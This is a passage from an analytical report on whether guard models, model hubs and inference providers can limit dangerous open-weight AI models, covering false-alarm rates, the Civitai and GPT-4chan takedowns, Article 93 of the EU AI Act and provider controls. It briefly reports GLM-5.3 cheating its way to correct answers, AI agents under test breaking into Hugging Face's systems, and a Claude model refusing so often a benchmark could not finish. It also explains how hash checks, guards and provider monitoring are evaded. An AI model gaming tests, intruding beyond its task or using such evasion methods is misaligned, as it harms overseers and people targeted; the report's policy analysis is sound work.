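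A sensible response to a newly discovered capability would be to publish a written policy immediately, collect examples while operators use it, and train a faster classifier later. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy approach when developers don't have enough samples to train a good classifier, which would nearly always be the case here. The fix would still reach only operators who update their guard, but replacing a policy file disrupts an application much less than replacing its model.

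Flaws in a model's actions are harder to guard against than flaws in its text. *BraveGuard* (2026) studies guards for agents that operate computers. On one of its tests, Qwen3Guard caught only 15.8% of unsafe behaviour. A version retrained for agents caught 63.9%, with 67.4% accuracy. An ordinary Llama model caught 98.3%, but its accuracy was only 55.2% because it labelled almost everything unsafe.

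A standard guard would probably have missed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempt to upload a test file to Beijing, because a short upload command fits none of the usual harm categories. A custom rule against unrequested uploads might catch it. But Cohere saw the fault in fewer than one call in 100,000, so a guard that wrongly flagged 2% of calls would raise about 2,000 false alarms for each real attempt. Blocking connections to unapproved addresses would be simpler and more reliable.

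### When harmful and legitimate requests look alike

Guard models have particular trouble with computer security, because a security tester and a criminal may both ask for code that exploits the same known flaw in a web server. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard both list hacking as a harm, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* counts vulnerability research and incident response among the benefits of open weights, since defenders can run the models on their own systems.

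Suppose 1,000 people send that request in the same words, and 950 are testers and 50 are criminals. A guard that receives only the text can't tell them apart. If it blocks everyone, it stops all 50 criminals and all 950 testers. If it blocks half the requests at random, it stops about 25 criminals and 475 testers. More training wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups.

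The operator may know who its users are and what they are allowed to do. A security firm knows that its users are employees and knows which machines they have permission to attack, so it can write a policy that allows exploits against those machines. A hospital can block all requests for exploit code on its appointment chatbot, because patients don't need it. A developer who publishes one policy for everybody must choose between obstructing defenders and letting criminals through. If the policy is too strict, security firms will presumably turn it off.

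Dangerous information should be easier to block when few people have a legitimate need for it. Blocking step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent would inconvenience hardly anyone, although a guard model might also block related questions from chemistry students.

### What false alarms do at scale

Harmful requests are probably rare in most services, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more wrong blocks than correct ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would block 900 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones.

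There are 1,000 harmful requests, and the guard blocks 900 of them. Of the 999,000 harmless ones, it blocks 19,980. Only 900 of its 20,880 blocks, or 4.3%, are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct blocks is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

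Published error rates would give the following results for the same million requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* also reports on a companion guard with 0.8 billion weights that checks prompts, and the HaloGuard row is for that guard. Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 are for answers in English, so that row treats each request as one answer.

| Guard | Source of error rates | Harmful requests blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
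|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative guard | 90% caught, 2% false alarms | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
| HaloGuard prompt guard (0.8B) | *HaloGuard 2.0* | 905 | 42,957 | 2.1% |
| WildGuard (7B) | *Safety-Flag* | 891 | 130,869 | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | *Safety-Flag* | 655 | 47,952 | 1.3% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | *Safety-Flag* | 498 | 37,962 | 1.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Meta | 690 | 109,890 | 0.6% |

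The table probably overstates the false alarms in an ordinary service. Test sets often include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, while most real requests are about recipes, emails and code. The rows also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the guards. But the table shows that a high benchmark score is a poor guide to performance on live traffic. The HaloGuard prompt guard has a precision of 91.8% in testing, where harmful items are common, and about 2% in the table, where they are rarer.

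Operators can reduce false alarms with a second check. If a slower guard examined the 20,880 flagged requests in the first example, cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, the service would block 810 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones. This assumes that the two guards make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because they may have learned from similar data. An operator could also respond to a flag with a more cautious answer instead of a refusal. Having people review every flag would take 348 hours at one minute each.

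### Who actually runs one

A guard has to run somewhere between the user and the model, on a machine that the user doesn't control. An inference provider or a firm that offers customers a chatbot can run one, and some cloud platforms switch on filters by default. People who run a model on their own computer have to install the guard themselves. This is the case for local users of Muse Glimmer, Meta's open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as designed for local use.

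Nobody appears to have surveyed how many operators run guards, so the nearest evidence is download counts. Llama Guard 4 had 154,991 downloads in a month on Hugging Face in mid-2026, about a twentieth of the three million or more that Casper and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120b. This doesn't show that one gpt-oss user in twenty has a guard, because download counts are unreliable and operators may use other guards, write their own filters or buy a filtering service.

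Installing a guard model takes some effort. Meta asks people who download Llama Guard 4 for their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, while Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are available under Apache 2.0. At two bytes per weight, Llama Guard 4 takes up about 24 gigabytes, more than many of the models people run on laptops, while the smallest Qwen3Guard takes up just over one. Support in other software also varies. According to Mozilla.ai's page on *Llama Guard*, its toolkit works with version 3 and deliberately leaves out version 4.

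A guard can also delay replies. Most guards check a finished answer, so the user either waits for it or sees text that the guard may later reject. Alibaba's streaming version of Qwen3Guard instead checks each token as the model generates it, but is somewhat less accurate.

If only some operators run a guard, its effect depends on where the harmful requests go. Suppose 40% of the million requests pass through the illustrative guard. If the harmful ones are spread evenly, 400 of them reach the guard and it blocks 360, or 36% of all harmful requests. If misusers go where no guard runs, it blocks almost none. The guarded services block 7,992 harmless requests in either case, because the harmless traffic doesn't move. An operator has a good reason to switch off a guard that regularly annoys customers but almost never blocks a real misuser.

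Real traffic would probably fall between these cases. If 800 of the harmful requests came from casual misusers spread evenly across services and 200 from determined misusers who avoided guards, the guard would block 288. Skilled users can evade a guard, and anyone who runs the weights can leave it out.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, it is still useful to release outside safeguards with a model, because they can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give other developers something to build into their products. Customers of a firm's chatbot get this protection automatically and can't turn it off. Developers could make guards more common by releasing a small one with each model and including it in the standard installation instructions, so that operators get it unless they remove it.

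## Can model-hosting sites take a model out of circulation?

A guard model works only where an operator installs it, but a model hub can affect everyone who hasn't downloaded a model yet by no longer distributing its files. The hub can't delete copies people already have or make other hubs remove theirs.

A removal therefore lasts only if nobody who has the files uploads them again. If *n* people have downloaded a model and each has an independent chance *q* of re-uploading it, the chance that no public copy returns is

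(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

If the re-upload rate *q* is one in 10,000, a model with 1,000 downloaders has about a 90% chance of staying off the public internet. With 100,000 downloaders, the chance is about 0.005%. The rate is invented, but the formula shows why a hub might be able to remove an obscure model permanently if it acts early, and almost certainly can't do so with a popular one.

### The available steps

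Hugging Face can act against a model without deleting it. Its content policy is quoted in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Under the policy, staff may ask the uploader to make changes, drop the item from rankings, tag it "Not for All Audiences", disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. For models that users flag as high risk, Hugging Face also considers asking the owner to make the model private, or gating it so that visitors must request access.

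The tag stops almost nobody, since a visitor can dismiss the warning with one click. Dropping a model from rankings hides it from people browsing the site but not from anyone who has its address. A gate takes more effort to pass. The sample form in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* asks for a company, a country and an intended use, and includes a checkbox promising non-commercial use. Someone determined to misuse the model can lie on the form, but they still have to wait for approval if the owner reviews requests manually.

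Hugging Face used several of these steps in 2022 on GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from a hateful 4chan board. He had the model post there more than 30,000 times, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the features that let people run it with a click. Staff then gated the model, using a feature that, according to The Gradient, they had rushed out for this case, and finally blocked downloads.

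In *Conditions for availability*, a discussion Kilcher opened on the model's page, a staff member said the team could find no licence or gate that would limit the model to research use. By then, another participant had already posted links to two copies on the Internet Archive. Kilcher asked whether he could add an alternative download link to the page, and the staff member guessed that he could not.

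Hubs have more power when they also run the model. Hugging Face's Spaces are apps that let visitors use a model in a web browser without downloading it, so closing a Space cuts off people who have no copy and no machine that could run one. In no-mad's *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee tells a Space's owner that the company has flagged the page after a private report about its image gallery, and will reinstate it once the owner removes the material or adds guardrails.

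### Who can make a hub act

A developer can delete its own model page, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it needs the hosting site's help to remove copies uploaded by others. The most formal route is a copyright complaint. If the uploader contests the complaint, Hugging Face passes the reply to the developer, who has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

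This route is weak for most open-weight models. Apache 2.0 and MIT allow re-uploads, so the developer could at most complain that a mirror lacks the licence text, which the uploader could quickly add. Under a stricter licence, the developer might have to persuade a court that it owns copyright in the weights, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it does.

Any user can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. The uploader can then respond, and everyone else can see the reported problem.

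Political considerations may also play a part. *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, by the technology news site 404 Media, describes how the hub took down several models that generated singing in the Chinese president's voice, while China was blocking the hub. A co-founder who removed one of them cited another program's ban on political uses and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonation without consent. The hub applied its rule unevenly, as 404 Media found similar models of Joe Biden still available. The report doesn't establish that Beijing asked for the removals.

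Payment companies can influence hubs more simply. A hub that sells subscriptions needs a processor for its customers' card payments, and the processor can refuse without proving that anything is illegal.

### How the written rules differ

Most hub rules began as rules about content, and they suit pictures and posts better than models. A model file doesn't contain photographs of people, but it may produce thousands of such images. GitHub's *Sexually Obscene Content* policy bans pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery, including computer-generated images, but allows some nudity in art and education. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Neither rule settles what to do with a file that can make such images but also has innocent uses.

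Since May 2025, Civitai has banned models designed to recreate real people, whatever the images are for. Moderators only have to identify the person a model depicts, which is far easier than predicting how people will use it. Hugging Face had no explicit ban of this kind when 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* appeared in July 2025. The drawback of Civitai's rule is that it also removes models people might use for satire, such as two of Vladimir Putin.

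Hugging Face's policy also requires users, before they upload content, to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could help generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes the clause under Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. No comparable clause plainly covers a language model that is found to be good at writing attack code a year after release. Hugging Face could still treat such a model as high risk, but staff would be judging the model's abilities rather than enforcing a rule about its contents.

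For ModelScope and the Ollama library, who runs the site probably matters more than the wording of its rules. Alibaba runs ModelScope and develops the Qwen models, so it could delete a Qwen model's official files and every mirror on that hub without persuading anyone else. A US or European developer would have to persuade Alibaba to remove a mirror from ModelScope.

The Ollama program downloads models from the Ollama library by default. Typing a plain name such as llama3 fetches whichever files the library lists under that name. If Ollama pointed the name to a safer version, newcomers following an old tutorial would get that version. These newcomers seem to be one reason Llama 3 keeps appearing on new servers.

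### The Civitai ban

Civitai announced a ban on models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new AI rules in the United States and Europe. The site had become an important source of tools for making sexual images of people, mostly women, without their consent. Many of these tools were LoRAs, small sets of adjustments that make an existing image generator produce images of a particular person.

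Users had begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change. When the company announced the ban, it gave uploaders a short period before deleting their models, and the archiving sped up. Hundreds of people joined the channel. Some shared a program that copied models in batches from Civitai to Hugging Face, which also hosted the program. The notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave the archivists time to work, which raised *q* in the formula above.

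Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, collected records from Civitai and found that it had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Using their list, 404 Media traced more than 5,000 of them, about a tenth, to Hugging Face. More may have survived on other sites and private machines. Still, Civitai's ban on these models probably made many of the obscure ones much harder to find.

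The archivists disguised the re-uploads with names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate website let users enter a model's old name, its former Civitai address or its file fingerprint, and gave them sample images and links to the copies on Hugging Face. The payment companies got what they wanted, because they no longer had to process money for a site offering these models, but anyone who knew about the lookup site could still get thousands of them.

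### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. More than a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still available. At least one was aimed at making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. Just a few accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection, and one of their owners mentioned the archive project in a profile.

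Transformer, a publication about AI, sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025, the company had removed some of them and left others, and it had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said the team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report more. Nobody appears to have published a later count of how many of these models remain on Hugging Face. The Zurich list would make a count fairly easy, at least for unaltered files.

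A year later, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined Spaces instead of model files. It tested the models behind the top image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine models did so without any workaround. AI Forensics also found evidence that only 3% of the Spaces it audited checked their output.

Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Delangue two days after the report came out. Her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, asked how many Spaces Hugging Face had identified as able to make such images and how many it had removed. According to the letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a gap in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools, but said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform.

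Hugging Face doesn't need to read every prompt on its 1.5 million Spaces to find the worst ones. In August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that sends a test request to a Space and checks whether it produces a non-consensual intimate image. The group reports that the prototype automatically found Spaces that could. Hugging Face could start with the most popular image editors, where closing a single Space would affect the most people.

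### Recognising a copy

The simplest way to recognise a re-upload is by its hash, the file fingerprint that 404 Media used to trace the Civitai models. Hugging Face already shows the hashes of large files on its site, so it could block exact copies of a known model just by checking each new upload against a list of blocked hashes.

The Civitai archivists made the copies especially easy to detect, because their lookup site relied on the same hashes. People looking for a model can use a matching hash to check that nobody has tampered with the file, but moderators can also use it to identify the file. Hugging Face's failure to catch these copies in 2025 therefore wasn't due to a hard technical problem.

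Someone can easily avoid a hash check by storing a model's weights at a different precision. The participant who posted the Internet Archive links to GPT-4chan also listed the hashes of two copies, one storing each weight in four bytes and the other in two. The hashes, which began 833c and db31, were completely different, although the two copies would behave almost identically.

Changing a file's format, splitting it into several files or editing a description inside it also changes its bytes, and so its hash, even when every weight stays the same. A hub could get around this by hashing each layer's weights separately and ignoring how the file packages them. Compression would still defeat the check, because it changes the weights themselves.

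Model names and declared base models help a hosting site find derivatives whose makers identify the original, such as a compressed copy, but they don't help it find a banned model that someone has uploaded only as "Test model".

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of models' weights and can recognise a copy after compression or light fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute thinks people can evade this kind of tracing with some effort, but that it could still be useful, as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. The institute expects the main obstacle to be building such tracing into hosting sites.

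Approximate matching also makes mistakes, and these would add up over the many comparisons a large hub would make. Hugging Face held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics (2026). Checking all of them against 50,000 banned models would take 145 billion comparisons. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, the hub would have 145,000 false matches to sort out. At one in a billion, it would have 145. A hub could instead check only new uploads and compare each one only with banned models of the same design.

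Some correct matches would be versions retrained to remove the fault, so the hub would have to test each match or delete the repaired models along with the faulty ones.

AI Forensics' prototype avoids the matching problem because it looks at what an app does, and a renamed, compressed copy still makes the same pictures. But the method works on running apps, and most uploads are only files. Testing all 2.9 million models for ten minutes each would take about 480,000 machine-hours, though the hub could skip the majority, which are not image generators. Testers would also need legal permission before checking for child sexual abuse material, because a positive test would create some.

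### Powers to withdraw or recall

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The power has been enforceable since August 2026. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

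The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the finished products built around models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop it from reaching the market. Recalling it means trying to get it back from the firms using it, take it out of service or disable it. Much of this makes little sense for a file of model weights, because a firm that returned the weights would still have a copy and the developer couldn't disable them remotely.

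However, the definition covers measures that aim at those results, whether or not they succeed. The Commission could therefore probably require a developer to delete its official pages, ask hubs to remove mirrors, tell inference providers to stop, write to everyone who gave contact details to get access to the model, and publish a replacement. A large developer with European customers would have strong reasons to comply. But a firm that received the developer's letter and kept running the model wouldn't breach Article 93, because the article binds the developer.

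Article 93 also does not bind a hub that only stores someone else's model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* argued in early 2024 that hubs fell between the EU's rules for online platforms and its rules for AI. The Digital Services Act, the main EU law on platforms, does give hosts a reason to act, because a host can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content up. But it is hard to decide whether a file of weights is illegal content. A formal Commission request against the model would make it much harder for a hub to ignore complaints about mirrors.

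An amendment to the AI Act that takes effect on 2 December 2026 bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both the EU and the UK have been moving against "nudify" apps, as Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* notes. A Space that undresses people on request looks like a clear target for the EU ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers a LoRA file, because the file does nothing until someone loads it into an image generator, and the Act treats models and systems differently.

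The UK government took a different approach in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. As introduced, the bill would make it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator built for child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. The offence applies only once Parliament has passed it and ministers have brought it into force. The ban on possession matters more than the bill's effect on hubs, because it covers copies on private machines, which takedowns can't remove. The police would still have to find those copies, usually while investigating something else. The risk of prison would probably deter a determined misuser more than the trouble of finding a new download link.

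Banning possession suits tools with no legitimate use. A general language model that can also write attack code has millions of harmless users, and a ban would make them criminals.

### Is removal a significant barrier?

Bengio and colleagues write that hubs such as GitHub and Hugging Face create "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users" when they remove a model, although motivated people can still find copies. Their only source for this is the Hugging Face page of GPT-4chan, which shows that the hub blocked the model but has no figures on how many people then gave up. The attached discussion includes directions to two other copies.

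The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that stopping downloads "can still slow proliferation", but doesn't estimate by how much. The claim therefore rests mainly on the reasonable idea that some people will give up if a model becomes harder to get.

AI Forensics' research provides some indirect support. The group set up image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. If Hugging Face closed every free web page of this kind, these visitors would have to find another site, or find a model, install software and get access to a suitable graphics card. Many would probably stop, though the study didn't follow anyone after a closure.

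In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image Communities*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that technically skilled makers of these images tend to gather in particular places, such as 4chan. If most other users lack those skills, removing the easy tools should affect them more. But people also use the forums to share resources and strategies, so one skilled person can make a banned model easy for many others to use. The Civitai lookup site did this, and Transformer's reporters easily found the models through it.

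Removal by a hosting site is probably a significant barrier when the site closes an app that people use in a browser, and a much smaller one when it deletes a file that a community wants to keep. A dangerous language model would fall somewhere between the two. Few people would archive it for a hidden ability in virology, but thousands would already have copies for ordinary reasons, and some would re-upload them because the deletion had broken their software.

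Hugging Face could use its own records to measure part of the effect of disabling a model. It could count how many accounts tried to download the model and then downloaded a known copy elsewhere on the site. The count would miss downloads from torrents and other hubs, so it would understate how many people got around the removal.

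## Can inference providers cut off a dangerous capability?

When an inference provider stops running a model, its customers lose access immediately unless they can run the files themselves or find another provider. Few people can run the largest open-weight models of 2026, so providers have real control over who uses them. Providers have hardly any control over small models, which can run on one good graphics card.

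### Why people use a provider

Running a large model privately has a high upfront cost. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that DeepSeek-V3 needed eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost about $256,000 excluding servers. Using the same model over the network cost $1.10 per million output tokens. At that price, the chips would cost as much as about 230 billion output tokens, ignoring the smaller charge for input.

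Providers also handle setup and maintenance, and they often charge less than closed models cost. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* cites an estimate that the Chinese developer Z.ai's own service offered coding abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost.

Running a model privately gives people more control, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that it also lets a malicious user adapt the model and produce harmful material without being monitored.

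### How much memory a model needs

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. If a model has *N* weights and each takes up *b* bits, the weights need

*N* × *b* / 8 bytes.

A model with 2.4 trillion weights needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, and one with 27 billion needs about 13.5 gigabytes. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that, in practice, a model needs around 20% more memory than its own size. The table adds that 20% and uses their figures for the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost about $32,000. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model released in June 2026, at 750 billion weights.

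| Model size | Weights at 4 bits | With 20% extra | Hardware | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 16.2 GB | One 24 GB graphics card | Not estimated |
| 750 billion (GLM-5.2) | 375 GB | 450 GB | 4 H200s | $128,000 |
| 2.4 trillion | 1.2 TB | 1.44 TB | 11 H200s | $352,000 |

Servers commonly hold eight of these chips, so the largest model in the table needs at least two linked machines. Long conversations and many simultaneous users would require more memory. A user can keep part of a large model in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper, but the model then answers slowly. That might be tolerable for a few questions, but not for an agent that has to work through hundreds of steps.

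The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. It also warns that one such group can strip a model's safeguards and share the result. Others can then run a stripped 27-billion-weight model themselves, but for a 2.4-trillion-weight model they still need a cluster or a provider willing to host it. A provider's rules on altered models therefore matter as much as its rules on the official ones.

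### How much use runs through providers

Nobody appears to have published the share of open-model use that goes through providers. Data from OpenRouter and AI Ping cover only requests to hosted models, and the Ollama scans found only exposed private servers.

Providers' share also depends on whether one counts installed copies or tokens. Download figures are unreliable, but small models dominate them, which suggests that most installed copies run on people's own machines. Providers probably have a much larger share of tokens, because one provider can serve thousands of customers around the clock, while a model on a laptop is idle most of the day. For models that need more than $100,000 of chips, providers probably handle most of the use outside large organisations.

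### Dropping or replacing a model

A provider can stop offering a model. Programs that request it then get an error, and their owners have to choose another model. This gives open-weight models a shutdown date, which they otherwise lack.

The provider can also redirect requests to a different model. On its *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, DeepInfra says it has replaced the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with SDXL Turbo "due to low usage". Requests for the old model still work, but DeepInfra sends them to the new one and asks customers to update their code. The same mechanism would work for a safety fix, and it would move every customer using the model through that provider at once, including those who would never have read a warning.

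Redirecting requests to a newer version causes problems for customers who deliberately chose the old one. Their applications start giving different results on a date they didn't choose, and any fine-tunes they made of the old version stop working. Some will move to a provider that still runs the old version.

A redirect also improves safety only if the replacement is safer. The obvious successor to GLM-5.2 was GLM-5.3, released by Z.ai in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular tested the published version on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each requiring several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. A provider that moved its GLM-5.2 customers to GLM-5.3 would have given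 them a model more capable of cyberattacks.

### Filtering by default

A provider can run a guard model or another filter between its customers and the model, including for customers who would never have installed one themselves.

The large platforms differ in which filters they turn on by default. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure applied a filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm to open models that it sold by the token, but not to models that customers deployed on dedicated machines. Amazon Bedrock offered a similar filter, but customers had to set it up and attach it to their requests. Together let customers add a guard model such as Llama Guard by naming it in the request. OpenRouter passed requests for open models on to other companies, which usually did any filtering. Companies change these settings often. Azure's four categories do not include hacking, so even a platform that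 filters by default may let through a request for attack code.

### Checking customers and watching for abuse

A provider can check who its customers are, which would help it tell security testers apart from criminals who send the same request. It can ask for a company registration, a named contact and proof of permission to test the target systems, then give access to the capability to customers who supply all three.

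Anthropic limits access to Mythos, its closed cybersecurity model, over fears of misuse, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes identity checks and usage monitoring by hosting platforms and the firms that deploy models as the main controls left once the weights are public.

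Monitoring can also catch misuse that a filter on single requests would miss, such as 400 questions in one night about the same hospital's network, each of which might look harmless alone. A misuser can respond by splitting the work among several providers, so that each sees only a fragment. Requests sent through a router are even harder to monitor, because the provider may know only that they came from the router's account. Misusers can evade identity checks with stolen cards or shell companies, but the checks would deter casual misusers, who mostly won't bother with forged papers.

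### What the tests of GLM-5.2 found

A provider's own measures could matter a lot for a model like GLM-5.2. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls it the most cyber-capable open-weight model AISI had tested at the time. On narrow cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The article doesn't say whether SaferAI used Z.ai's own service or ran the weights itself. If it used the service, Z.ai had no working filter for these tasks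 in the one place where it could enforce one. If it ran the weights itself, the result describes only the model's trained refusals, and Z.ai's service might have blocked more.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this ambiguity by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit step by step. CAISI cautions that results could differ through Z.ai's or another company's service, especially on safeguards.

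The two sets of results are consistent if GLM-5.2 responds to how a request is worded, refusing someone who announces a plan to sabotage a company but helping someone who describes the same technical work as an exercise. If so, a provider that relied on the model's own refusals would mainly stop careless misusers. To stop the others, it would need a filter that follows long sequences of commands, or the identity checks described above.

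If providers blocked all exploit work, defenders would lose the capability too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a system that can stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. He seems right about hospitals, but identity checks could let Hugging Face's security staff keep the capability while making it harder for the ransomware group to get.

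Providers would also have to judge each model separately. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a joint evaluation by the US and UK institutes of Kimi K3, another large open-weight model from China. On 41 tasks based on real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

### Z.ai's two weeks of control

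Z.ai had the most control over GLM-5.3 while it was the only company that could run it. It had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise, and warned that the model was good at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and limited early access to selected security partners.

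For those two weeks, Z.ai could refuse a customer, filter a request or withdraw the model. The partners could look for flaws in their own software before anyone else had the tool, which is probably the main benefit of such a delay. After Z.ai released the weights, its controls covered only its own service. The safeguards inside the model were also weak. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in September that relatively simple techniques could get round them. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the model also refused nothing in Irregular's test.

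### Who can put pressure on providers

Regulators have paid more attention to developers than to the companies that run their models. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that runs the published weights, or compresses them to save memory, would presumably not take on those duties. In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

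Apache and MIT licences let a provider run a model without the developer's permission, so contracts give the developer little influence. But providers want the developer's next model a few days early so they can offer it on launch day, when interest is highest. Developers could give early access only to providers that install a recommended filter and agree to act on safety notices. This would be easier to enforce than a licence, because a developer can withhold early access without a court order.

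A ministry could refuse to buy cloud services from any company that offers a named model without identity checks, and a large cloud company would probably change its settings for all customers rather than lose public contracts. A ban on officials using the model would do much less, because the provider could still sell access to everyone else. Small providers with no government customers could ignore either rule.

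Reputation works in much the same way. Microsoft and Amazon sell to banks and hospitals, and would lose business if a newspaper reported that criminals had used their service to attack a hospital. A small, little-known company that competes on price has less to lose. Some may even see an opportunity to win customers who leave stricter providers.

### Competition and jurisdiction

Li and colleagues found 29 providers on the service they studied in late 2025. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, and 23 offered V3.1. If a developer asked 23 providers to drop a model, and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is 0.9²³, or about 9%. On average, about 21 would agree, and most of their customers could move to a provider that refused by changing an API address and key.

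Assuming that providers act independently is too pessimistic where the same law binds many of them, since one order could reach them all. But it also leaves out the last provider's incentive to keep hosting the model and gain the others' customers, which makes a complete cutoff less likely. Routing services can reduce the number of companies that have to agree. If OpenRouter stopped listing a model, its customers could no longer reach any provider of that model through the service, although they could still open an account with a provider directly.

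National borders limit even a legal order. In June 2026 the US government limited access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day later. Anthropic could carry out the order on its own models, but no single company could do the same for GLM-5.2, and an American order would not bind a provider in Beijing or Singapore.

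Chinese law may affect what providers in China filter. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford University as saying that China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. A Chinese provider could therefore follow local rules by refusing questions about Tiananmen Square and still help with an exploit. American customers who care about privacy may hesitate to send their data to China. A criminal probably cares less, and can ask for help without naming the target.

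### Renting the machines instead

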